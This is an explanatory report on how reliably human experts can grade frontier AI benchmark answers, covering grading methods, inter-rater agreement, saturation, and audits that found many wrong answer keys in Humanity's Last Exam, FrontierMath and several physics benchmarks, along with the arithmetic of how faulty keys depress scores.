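# Forecasting when AI outputs outrun experts' ability to grade them

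## What does it take for a human expert to grade an AI's answer?

Researchers measure what an AI system can do mainly by giving it a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Most of the systems tested are large language models, programs that produce text, code and documents in response to written requests. A benchmark score is only as reliable as someone's knowledge of which answers are right. Any literate adult could grade early benchmarks on subjects such as grade-school arithmetic. As models improved, researchers moved to subjects in which only a specialist can grade the answers, so they came to depend on doctors, lawyers, mathematicians and other professionals.

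That arrangement needs reliable human grading, which means that qualified people, within a stated budget of time and money, reach the right verdict often enough to tell a better system from a worse one. The definition includes a budget because somebody could check almost any answer if they had years to do it.

### Three ways to grade

The simplest method is to compare a model's answer with a benchmark's answer key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The answer is a number, and checking it against the key is so mechanical that a small language model did the grading. It only had to recognise equivalent answers, such as a fraction and a decimal with the same value. Expertise was needed earlier, to write and review the questions. Contributors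 made over 70,000 attempts to write questions that the leading models of the day could not answer, and about 13,000 of these reached human reviewers.

Much professional work has no single correct answer, so graders use a rubric, a written list of criteria with points. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) works through a case in which a clinician describes a haemophilia patient whose joint bleed will not stop and whose blood pressure is falling. An answer earns 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it never directs the clinician to emergency help. The score is the sum of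 the points divided by the total of the positive points, with negative scores counted as zero. The example answer mentioned fluids but met no other positive criterion and incurred the penalty, so it earned 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25 points and scored 0, compared with 0.28 without the penalty.

Rubrics get longer as the work they grade gets longer. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) grades summaries of legal cases against 26 items, including the cause of action and the remedy the plaintiff sought.

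In a blind pairwise comparison, the grader picks the better of two outputs without knowing who or what made them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of computer-based work in 44 occupations, uses this method. For example, a request might ask for a slide deck based on attached spreadsheets. An experienced professional makes one deck and a model makes another. A different professional in the same occupation then reads the request, opens the files and ranks the two unlabelled decks. Nobody has to write down what a perfect deck looks like. The blinding is imperfect because outputs can contain clues to their source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

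Expert labour enters each method at different points.

| Example | Writing | Solving | Reviewing | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key: Phan and colleagues | A specialist writes the question | The same specialist supplies the answer and the reasoning | One to three expert reviews, then a final approval | A model compares short answers |
| Rubric: Ruan and colleagues, legal summaries | Experts write the rubric, in over 10 hours | A lawyer writes a reference summary, over 10 hours for a complex case | People check how the reference maps onto the rubric | Models extract each item and compare it with the reference |
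| Blind pairwise comparison: Patwardhan and colleagues | A professional writes the request | A professional does the task, in 404 minutes on average | Five human reviews of each task on average | Professionals, at over an hour per comparison |

Experts only have to write an answer key or rubric once per question, and it can then be reused to test later models with little extra work. Pairwise comparison takes new expert time for every model. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three outputs per task from each model and had three people grade each output, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model across 220 tasks.

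### What agreement between graders measures

Inter-rater agreement is how often independent graders give the same verdict on the same item. The plain percentage flatters them, because some agreement is luck. Two coins tossed together match about half the time, as Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, point out to their readers, who are veterinary eye specialists. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

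kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Suppose two graders mark the same 100 answers from a strong model. Both pass 89 answers, both fail 1, and they split on the other 10, five in each direction. Their observed agreement is 0.90. Each grader has passed 94 answers and failed 6. If they had assigned those verdicts at random, both would pass an answer with probability 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 and both would fail it with probability 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036, so chance agreement is 0.8872. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11. Suppose the same graders then mark 100 answers from a weaker model. Both pass 45, both fail 45, and they again split on 10, five in each direction. Observed agreement is still 0.90, but chance agreement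 drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.80.

The same thing happens with real data. Kowalska and colleagues describe two examiners who judged the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on 53 (88%). Kappa was only 0.18, because nearly every dog passed. When the researchers artificially rebalanced the passes and failures but kept all seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case in which kappa is negative despite high raw agreement.

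So a low kappa does not prove bad grading. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that graders may pass nearly everything because nearly everything is right, and kappa does not reflect that expertise. A low kappa is still a warning, because graders may disagree about the rare failures that separate one strong model from another. In the invented example, at least one grader failed each of 11 answers, but both failed only one of them. As models improve and most answers pass, kappa will tend to fall even if graders are just as careful, which is a good reason to publish the raw agreement and the agreement expected by chance beside it. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, reports all three. Its AI judge (a language model that marks another model's output) agreed with human raters on 96.2% of verdicts, against 57.6% expected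 by chance, for a kappa of 0.911.

Agreement looks worse in medicine. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians and found that they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The physicians passed 77% of what they marked, so they would agree about 65% of the time if they marked at random at that rate. By the formula above, their kappa is between 0.35 and 0.4.

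These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. When two graders disagree on a pass-or-fail question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong, so disagreement on 10% of items means that their error rates average at least 5%. Agreement sets no upper limit on error, because two graders who learned the same mistake from the same textbook will agree on it every time. *HLE-Verified* (2026) notes that Humanity's Last Exam contained wrong reference answers and ambiguous wording despite expert review. Independent errors do less harm than shared ones, which bias the results in the same direction each time. Over hundreds of items, independent errors largely average out, so a noisy panel can still rank two systems correctly.

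### The "post-comprehension regime"

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, have a name for the situation in which current benchmark methods can no longer measure any significant improvement in the best models. They call it the post-comprehension regime, and say that one or more of four conditions hold in it:

1. People cannot reliably write frontier questions, meaning questions hard enough to test the best models.
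2. People cannot verify reference answers, even when a model proposes one.
3. People cannot evaluate whole answers.
4. People cannot tell real difficulty from ambiguity or a badly posed question.

By one account, good questions are scarce because each one has to be too hard for the best models, have a definite answer and take a reasonable amount of expert effort. Authors who lengthen a problem to make it harder often add more ambiguity than difficulty. Difficulty is also hard to judge. A problem may look hard because it needs a new idea, because its author left something out, because the reader lacks some background, or because it has no solution, and only someone who could nearly solve it can tell which.

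Marro and colleagues contrast certifying a 50-page proof with checking whether one disputed step follows from the step before. A reader may still be able to check that step long after the full proof becomes too hard to certify, and their proposed protocol has people rule only on narrow claims of that kind. Calculators, search engines and AI assistants extend what a person can check, but Marro and colleagues think the limit remains because the person still has to use the tool correctly and trust its output.

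This is mostly an argument about where things are heading, and its definition is loose because it requires only "one or more" of several conditions that affect grading very differently. Someone who could never find the prime factors of a huge number can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying, so a person may be able to grade an answer perfectly without being able to solve the problem. Only the loss of verifiable reference answers and the loss of whole-answer evaluation directly affect whether a grader can judge an answer. If there are too few hard questions, or too few people who can tell which questions are hard, graders are still competent but have too little worth grading.

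### Four ways grading can fail

The most obvious failure in grading is a wrong verdict. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 30 runs by AI agents that operate a computer, all of which human annotators had marked as successful, and judged 8 of them to be failures. The review used the paper's own guidelines, so a stricter standard may account for some of the 8. Graders give wrong verdicts when the work exceeds their skill or attention, and these errors can go unnoticed because mistaken graders can be confident and unanimous.

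Disagreement among graders changes on a different timeline, because it depends on how settled a field's standards are. In some fields it predates AI. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance, and only 48% on one borderline category. In HealthBench, physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers but disagreed on those in between. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the scenario more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer scenarios should therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, because this factor explained about 3% of the variation. Better models could also reduce disagreement on pass-or-fail criteria by producing fewer borderline answers, but they would make pairwise comparison harder because graders would more often have to choose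 between two good outputs.

Cost and delay can end grading while experts are still able to do it. An oncologist's time for labelling can cost up to $500 an hour, and some tasks take several hours, according to *Metric Match* (2026). In GDPval, a first review took 109 minutes on average, about a quarter of the time a professional needed to do the task from scratch. The date when grading becomes too expensive or slow depends on wages, the length of the work and what the organisation running the test will pay, so a well-funded laboratory would reach it later than a university group grading the same field.

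Expert reviewers are also scarce. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, finished GDPval tasks about 90 times as fast as the professionals, taking under five minutes each. At 109 minutes per review, a single copy running continuously would occupy about two dozen reviewers. Higher pay does not quickly create more specialists, and in narrow subjects there may be hardly any to hire. *DeepFact* (2026), a study of how to check facts in long AI-written research reports, finds expertise so fragmented that having several annotators settle a dispute is impractical. The shortage affects anyone who wants a human to read everything a model produces much sooner than it affects a benchmark, because a few hundred well-chosen outputs are enough to compare two systems.

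A field can therefore lose one kind of grading years before another. Mathematicians might still reach correct verdicts on long proofs well after checking a hundred of them has become impractical. Physicians can still mark an answer in minutes, although they have never agreed closely with each other.

### Saturation is a different problem

A benchmark can also stop being useful while grading remains easy. It saturates when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks. It measures saturation as exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The measure nears 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty.

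The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues adjust for test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treat a test of *n* questions as though it had only √*n*. For a 2,500-question test on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, their index is about 0.89, which they class as high. If all 2,500 questions were counted, it would be about 0.002, or very low. They report that the order of the benchmarks changes little between the two settings, but only 18% of benchmarks stay in the same class. This evidence makes widespread saturation plausible, but the exact share is uncertain.

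Saturation can be good news, because if the test was valid, models have mastered the task and anyone can still confirm that their answers are right. It differs from reaching human level, since two models can both beat people and still have very different scores. A harder test fixes saturation but makes grading failures worse. Grading can fail even on a benchmark where every model scores low and the scores are widely spread.

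GDPval shows that saturation and the limits of expert grading can be separate problems. Its main measure, the share of comparisons that a model wins, has no fixed ceiling, because Patwardhan and colleagues can replace the human work in the comparison with the output of ever stronger models. The measure can therefore avoid saturation as long as professionals can still tell which of two outputs is better.

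## How often are expert-written answer keys wrong?

Expert-written answer keys are wrong much more often than their makers first estimate. Audits published in 2025 and 2026 found defects in roughly 15% to 60% of the questions in benchmarks meant to challenge the best models. The range is wide because the auditors chose questions differently and counted different things. Most counted benchmark errors, meaning any defect in the question or its key. A 40% error rate can therefore include many questions where the key gives the answer the author intended but the wording leaves out an assumption.

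GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry published in 2023, was an early attempt to measure errors in an answer key before release. Two experts in the question writer's field, who held or were studying for doctorates, tried to answer each question, and the writer could revise it after the first attempt. The experts agreed with the key 65% of the time, or 74% excluding clear mistakes that they later recognised as their own. Skilled people from other fields agreed with it 34% of the time, although they spent over half an hour per question on average and could search the web.

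The remaining 26% is not the key's error rate, because an expert who disagrees with the key may be wrong, and one who agrees may have guessed from the four options. The result does show that a single expert's disagreement proves little on questions this hard.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The process used to build Humanity's Last Exam let errors through. Phan and colleagues kept only questions that the leading models of the day got wrong. A question with a wrong key passes that filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Human reviewers then checked the questions, but they did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

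In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research directly contradicted the official answer or its reasoning in 29% of them (±3.7 percentage points). FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models could not answer. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

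Phan and colleagues estimated expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole exam. For biology, chemistry and health they found about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to make a question count as disputed. The counting rule therefore explains much of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's. Neither estimate is strictly an error rate, since a dissenting expert can be mistaken and published papers contradict each other.

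*HLE-Verified*, released in February 2026, covers all 2,500 questions. Its makers work at Alibaba, and the models they tested on it included Alibaba's own Qwen models. Outside specialists first judged each question, answer and explanation. AI models then attempted each question eight times, which showed where they sharply disagreed with the key. In-house experts made the final decision. When a question looked fixable, two separate teams proposed corrections, and another expert chose one or combined them.

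This process passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the 1,143 revisions fixed only the worked explanation, which plays no part in scoring, so these counts don't show that nearly three-quarters of the exam was faulty.

The test results allow a better estimate. The researchers reported how much each model's score rose on the full set, and how much it rose on just the questions whose wording or key had changed. If the score on unchanged questions stays about the same, then:

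gain on the full set = share of questions changed × gain on the changed questions

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on the changed questions, which implies that about 26% of the questions were changed (9.95 / 38.04). The same calculation for the six other models gives 24% to 29%. About a quarter of the text-only questions therefore had a change that could affect a score.

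That quarter includes some repairs to notation, which accounted for 95% of the wording defects in computer-science questions, but excludes any wrong keys among the 689 uncertain questions. Most defective answers were simply wrong. These made up about 70% of answer defects in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine. One question described a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the muscles that move the eye, and asked where the damage was. The answer in the key was the reticular formation, a network of cells running through the brainstem, but the correct answer was the midbrain, where that nerve originates.

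The answers that reviewers marked "uncertain" are more direct evidence of whether experts can still grade. Among the mathematics questions that did not pass the first check, reviewers called 37% of the answers invalid and 60% valid, so they could nearly always decide. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could not decide on roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers. The researchers used "uncertain" for questions that needed expertise they did not have, so the label partly reflects which reviewers were available.

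### FrontierMath

FrontierMath has the best record of how estimates of the error rate changed over time. The research group Epoch AI built it with more than 60 mathematicians and funding from OpenAI. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced it as a set of unpublished problems that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. Each answer is a large number or a complicated mathematical object, so a program can check it and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right.

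Other expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch AI then commissioned second reviews of a random sample, which found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this with the error rate of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs. They said they were expanding their review process and the rewards they paid for finding errors.

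At that point none of the tested models could solve more than 2% of the problems, so they could do little to expose errors in the answer key. A model that is almost always wrong will disagree with the key on almost every problem, whether or not the key is right. Each disagreement becomes worth checking once a model solves most of the problems.

By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the private problems in FrontierMath's three lower tiers at least once. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives the original estimate of the error rate as 7%, slightly above the 1 in 20 in the announcement. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, but assumed 10% to be conservative. While testing versions of GPT-5.2 on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, Epoch AI also found issues with two problems through the models' answers. Epoch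 AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* says that GPT-5.2 Pro should have received credit for solving both.

In 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the whole FrontierMath benchmark with help from AI. In a notice dated 11 May on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, it said that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags were probably valid. People then checked the problems. Version 2 appeared on 12 June, and the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which together are 42% of the original 350. That is a larger share than the AI-assisted review had flagged, so the human check did more than remove false alarms.

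Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the faults as "small but critical errors". Models ranked in much the same order on the corrected version, but all scored higher. The changelog does not separate wrong answers from faulty wording or broken checking programs, so 42% is an upper limit on the share of problems with a wrong answer in the key.

Comparing the two reviews gives a rough idea of how many faults a second expert misses. If 42% of the problems in the early subsample were faulty and second reviewers found faults in 5%, they caught about one in eight. The benchmark grew between the two reviews and the standard for an error may have changed, so the real figure could be quite different. But if second reviewers had caught most of the faults, only a very large change could explain the gap between 5% and 42%.

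### Six physics benchmarks

In September 2026 researchers from Yale University and the trading firm Jump published an audit of six physics benchmarks. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, set out to explain why models scored badly on these tests when physicists found them so capable in practice. They sorted apparent failures into three categories:

- A **model error** is a wrong answer to a sound question with a correct key.
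- A **grader error** is a correct answer that the marking system rejects, although the question and key are sound.
- A **benchmark error** is a defect in the question or the key. This label takes priority, so a faulty question counts here whatever the model answered.

The graders in this study were programs. One of them gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key listed it in an equivalent form, √6P/18.

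UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics draw on existing exercises and exams, from undergraduate problems to Physics Olympiad level and beyond. Experts wrote new questions for the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt (research-level physics).

| Benchmark | Questions in the set | Questions audited | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
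|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CritPt | 70 | 56 | 21 | Unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 50 | 30 | Unknown | 2 |

Of the 308 errors, 194 were benchmark errors, 95 were grader errors and 19 were model errors. This total combines two kinds of audit. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the physicists examined every question in the audited set, whether or not a model had failed it. For the other four benchmarks, they examined only the 250 questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had been marked wrong on every attempt. The model was at fault in 12 of these 250 cases, or about 5%.

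Some of the faults were elementary. A question about the apparent angles between stars asked for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), and the key gave −√2, which is impossible because neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. The author had derived the correct expression but made an arithmetic error in the last step, and the answer should have been 2 − √2. Another question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector but gave no distance, speed or timing.

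Other flaws took a specialist to spot. A CritPt question asked for the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical magnet, without giving the equation that defines its energy. Physicists use two conventions for the spins in that equation, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. The question's author presumably had one convention in mind, so an AI that calculated correctly with the other would have been marked wrong.

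#### Who checked the questions, and what they saw

The two halves of the audit differ in how independent the checkers were. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, one specialist reviewed each question, with instructions to sketch their own approach before reading any reference solution. CritPt's official solutions are not public, so its reviewers worked out their own answers before comparing them with the model's. They could use AI tools but had to verify the results themselves. Because each question had only one reviewer, nobody can calculate how often a second specialist would have agreed.

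Physics doctoral students reviewed the other 250 cases. Besides the question and key, they saw the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have made them more likely to side with the model. Two students reviewed each of 196 cases, and one student reviewed each of the other 54. The pairs chose the same category in 140 cases (71%), and a third review settled the other 56.

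In 34 of those 56 disagreements, one student blamed the question or key and the other blamed the marking program, so neither blamed the model. They disagreed about whether the model was at fault in only 22 cases, so they agreed about that 89% of the time. But the students had all read the same AI-written review, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same figure would be from reviewers who hadn't seen one.

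The students and specialists still found real mistakes in the AI's answers. In one problem about particle interactions, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly calculated three factors of 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the factors. These physicists could tell a good answer from a bad one when they had time to check, and the answer keys were wrong because nobody had checked them as closely before.

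#### How far the corrected scores can be trusted

Among the three sets that experts wrote from scratch, CritPt had the largest reported change, with GPT-5.6-Sol going from 32.3% to 87.5%, but the two figures come from different tests. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran and marked the first, which averages five attempts at all 70 questions. The second averages four attempts at 54 questions, which Ansari and colleagues marked with their own system against answers that their reviewers had derived. They had audited only 56 of the 70 questions because they lacked specialists for the rest, and discarded two that they could not repair.

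Correcting the questions' wording explains little of the rise, because the model scored 82.6% under the new marking on the 56 audited questions in their original form. The choice of questions can't explain the whole rise either. Even if the model had failed every attempt at the 14 unaudited questions, its score across all 70 would have been 0.826 × 56 / 70, or about 66%, which is still twice the published figure.

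Most of the gap must therefore come from the marking system, the answer key, or differences in how the two groups ran the model. Artificial Analysis's marking may have rejected correct answers, as the programs for PHYBench and PRISM-Physics did, the official key may contain errors, or the new key and marking system may accept wrong answers. Someone with the official solutions could settle this by comparing them with the reviewers' answers question by question.

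A separate check by Anthropic, cited by Ansari and colleagues, gives some support to the higher figure. Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 of CritPt's problem statements and reported that its Fable 5.1 model scored 88.4% on the corrected version. Anthropic used a different model, different corrections and a different judge, and it has an interest in its own model's score. Still, both groups found that CritPt's published scores were far too low.

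The Humanity's Last Exam results are hard to interpret because the auditors removed faulty questions instead of repairing them, and looked for faults only among questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. The model's score on the physics part rose from 47.3% on 202 questions, or about 95.5 correct answers, to 78.7% on the 116 that remained. If the model had earned nothing on the 86 removed questions, deleting them would have raised its score to 95.5 / 116, or 82%, so deletion alone could account for the whole rise. That is a fair correction if the 86 questions were faulty, but a question whose wrong key happened to match the model's answer would have stayed in.

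CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest comparison because the physicists used the same marking system before and after their corrections. They checked all 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, and almost all of that change came from corrections to the questions and the key. The set is small, though, and each question had only one reviewer.

### Coding benchmarks

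In programming, the answer key is usually a set of automated tests that the model's code must pass. These tests can also be wrong, for instance by rejecting working code because it lacks a detail that wasn't in the request.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real problems in public software projects. OpenAI released it in 2024 as a curated version of an earlier benchmark that had faulty questions. Ansari and colleagues note that OpenAI's later audits found further defects in coding benchmarks, and in 2026 the company explained why SWE-bench Verified no longer measured the abilities of the best models. They also cite SciCode-Verified, an August 2026 revision of a scientific programming benchmark, on which scores rose substantially after experts made corrections. The history of SWE-bench Verified suggests that one dedicated round of expert cleaning is not enough to remove all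 the defects.

### Do harder questions have more errors, or do checkers find more of them?

Reported error rates have climbed as benchmarks have become harder, from about 5% for FrontierMath in 2024 to 42% in 2026 and 60% for CMT-Benchmark. Experts may make more mistakes when they write harder questions. If so, each new generation of questions will be less reliable than the last. Alternatively, the mistakes may always have been there, and auditors now find them with AI help. In that case, the same tools could make the next generation more reliable.

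An audit's reported error rate is roughly the true error rate times the share of errors the auditors catch, plus any false alarms. A single audit cannot separate these quantities.

FrontierMath gives the strongest evidence that better checking raises reported error rates, because its rate rose about eightfold while the problems stayed largely the same. UGPhysics also supports this explanation. Its questions are at undergraduate level, yet the Yale audit found at least 18 faulty questions in a random sample of 100, even though it checked only the 22 that the model had failed.

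In its review of FrontierMath, Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 (43%) and 19 of the 50 in the much harder Tier 4 (38%). There is no sign that the rate rises with difficulty, but with only 50 problems in Tier 4, the data are compatible with a true rate there anywhere from about 19 points lower to 10 points higher than in the other tiers. Reviewers may also have missed a larger share of the errors in Tier 4 because those problems are harder to check.

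In the physics audit, reviewers found benchmark errors in 13% to 26% of the questions in the three sets drawn from existing exercises, and in 38% to 60% of the questions they covered in the three sets that experts wrote from scratch. The greater difficulty of the expert-written questions may not explain the whole gap. Students and teachers have had years to find mistakes in old examination questions, while only the author and one or two reviewers may have checked a new research-level question. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the auditors also looked at every question in the audited set, so they had more chances to find errors.

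Selecting questions that models fail can raise the error rate over time even if writers are just as careful and checkers are no better. Of about 70,000 attempts at a question for Humanity's Last Exam, models failed to give the answer in the key for about 13,000. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong key and models failed all of those, 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%, would be faulty before any human review. The actual share of attempts with a wrong key is unknown, but the effect grows as models improve. A better model answers more of the sound questions, which the filter then discards, and it still "fails" nearly all the questions with a wrong key.

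A benchmark built by keeping only the questions that the best models get wrong will tend to collect its authors' mistakes. Auditing only the questions a model gets wrong introduces the same bias, but in an audit the bias is useful because it directs expensive reviewers to the questions most likely to be faulty.

#### What data would settle it

A study could separate these explanations by drawing questions at random from several levels of difficulty before any model has tried them. One group of experts would check them unaided, within a fixed number of hours. A second group would check the same questions with AI help, without seeing the first group's verdicts. Other specialists would then check each reported fault to exclude false alarms.

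The overlap between the two lists gives an estimate of the errors that both groups missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals by catching them twice. Suppose the unaided experts find 30 faulty questions in a sample of 200, the assisted experts find 60, and 20 questions are on both lists. The assisted group caught 20 of the 30 faults that the unaided group had found, which suggests that it catches about two-thirds of all faults. If so, its 60 finds imply a total of about 90:

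estimated total = (30 × 60) / 20 = 90

By the same reasoning, the unaided experts caught about a third of the errors. If the estimated total number of errors stayed level as questions became harder, while the share caught by unaided experts fell, better checking would explain the rise in reported errors. If the estimated total grew, harder questions would contain more mistakes.

The method assumes that when one group misses an error, the other group is no more likely to miss it too. That is doubtful for subtle errors, so the estimate would probably be too low. Researchers could test the assumption by planting known errors in sound questions and counting how many each group finds at each level of difficulty.

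Some of the necessary data may already exist. *HLE-Verified* used outside experts, AI attempts and in-house reviewers, and recorded what was wrong with each question. If the published data also showed which of these sources first spotted each fault, other researchers could calculate the overlap. They could also test whether models notice bad questions without knowing the key. After reviewers repaired defective wording, the models' stated confidence in their answers rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points on average, which suggests that low confidence could help direct human checkers to faulty questions.

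The proportion of faulty questions that experts can repair is a better guide to the future of human grading than the number they find. Physicists repaired 29 of 30 faulty questions in CMT-Benchmark and 19 of 21 in CritPt, which shows that specialists with enough time could still establish the right answers. In FrontierMath, Epoch AI removed 5 of the 128 faulty problems in Tiers 1 to 3 (4%) but 7 of the 19 in Tier 4 (37%). The changelog doesn't explain why, and some removals may have been for reasons unrelated to checking. If Epoch AI removed the problems because nobody could establish the right answer with reasonable effort, then experts are much less able to fix errors in the hardest mathematics, even though errors are no more common there.

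## What does a faulty answer key do to a model's score?

A model usually loses credit to a wrong key only when it answers the question correctly, so faulty keys lower strong models' scores much more than weak models' scores. For example, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one public FrontierMath problem had a wording mistake, and several models had been losing credit even though they correctly answered the problem as written.

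### The arithmetic

Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, meaning the share of questions it answers correctly, and let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong key. Suppose that wrong keys are just as common on the questions the model can answer as on the ones it can't. Suppose also that the model never happens to give the same wrong answer as the key. It then earns credit only when it and the key are both right:

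measured score = a × (1 − e)

A perfect model answers every question correctly (*a* = 1), so no model can score above 1 − *e*, where *e* is the fraction of answer keys that are wrong. If 10% of the keys are wrong, the highest possible score is 90%.

The answers that lose credit are a mixture. The model's real mistakes make up 1 − *a* of all questions, and correct answers to questions with a wrong key make up *ae*. Together they come to 1 − *a*(1 − *e*), which gives:

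share of marked errors in which the model was right = ae / (1 − a(1 − e))

On a test of 1,000 questions where the answer key is wrong on 100, a model with a true accuracy of 50% gives 500 right answers, loses credit for 50 of them and scores 45%. Of its 550 answers marked wrong, about 9% are correct. A model with a true accuracy of 95% gives 950 right answers, loses credit for 95 and scores 85.5%. Of its 145 answers marked wrong, about 66% are correct. Someone who reads the first model's marked errors will learn a lot about its weaknesses, but most of the second model's marked errors are faults in the key.

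Correct answers marked wrong outnumber the model's actual mistakes when its true accuracy, *a*, exceeds 1/(1 + *e*), where *e* is the share of keys that are wrong. That threshold is 91% if a tenth of the keys are wrong and 80% if a quarter are.

The same key also makes improvements look smaller. A model that goes from 95% to 99% eliminates four-fifths of its mistakes, but its marked errors fall only from 145 to 109. Ten of those 109 are real mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes how researchers retire a benchmark as saturated and blame the remaining errors on bad labels, although some are genuine failures. It proposes "platinum" benchmarks, cleaned carefully enough that a perfect score is possible.

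### When the assumptions fail

Models sometimes make the same mistake as the key. One UGPhysics question that Ansari and colleagues audited asks whether a particle on a spring with friction can return to its resting position sooner when the friction is below a certain critical level. The key's answer is no, probably because of the textbook rule that critical friction gives the fastest return without overshooting. But the question doesn't rule out overshooting, so the right answer is yes. GPT-5.6-Sol answered yes and lost credit, while a model that relied on the textbook rule would have received credit for answering no.

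To allow for this, let *b* be the model's accuracy on questions with a sound key and *m* the share of wrong keys that its answers match:

measured score = b(1 − e) + me

A model's answers can often match the key on faulty questions if *e* includes every kind of defect. Reviewers found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which would imply a ceiling of 40% if a model lost credit for every fault, but GPT-5.6-Sol scored 61.0% on the original questions. Some of the faults were unstated assumptions, and a model can often guess what the author meant. Comparing that score with the corrected score of 87.2% suggests that the faults lowered it about as much as wrong keys on 30% of the questions would have (1 − 61.0/87.2). An audit's error rate is therefore a poor substitute for *e* unless the audit identifies which faults make a model lose credit.

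Wrong keys may also be concentrated in hard questions, in which case they lower scores only once models start solving those questions. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 questions are easy and have correct keys, while half of the 200 hard ones have wrong keys. A model that solves only the easy questions scores 80%, which is accurate. A model that solves everything scores 90% instead of 100%, so 20 points of real progress appear as 10. FrontierMath's error rates don't show this pattern across its tiers, but other benchmarks may differ.

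Leaked keys have the opposite effect. A model that has trained on a test and its answers can reproduce the wrong ones too, and could in principle score 100% on a test with a ceiling of 90%, so a score above the ceiling is a reason to suspect a leak. The audit found 18 faulty questions among 100 from UGPhysics, which put the ceiling at 82%, yet GPT-5.6-Sol had scored 83.0% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.5%. UGPhysics draws on public material, so the models may have seen the answers. They may also have guessed what a faulty question was meant to ask, or matched a wrong key by luck on a yes-or-no question. We can't tell from the scores alone which of these happened.

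### What an audit of failures misses

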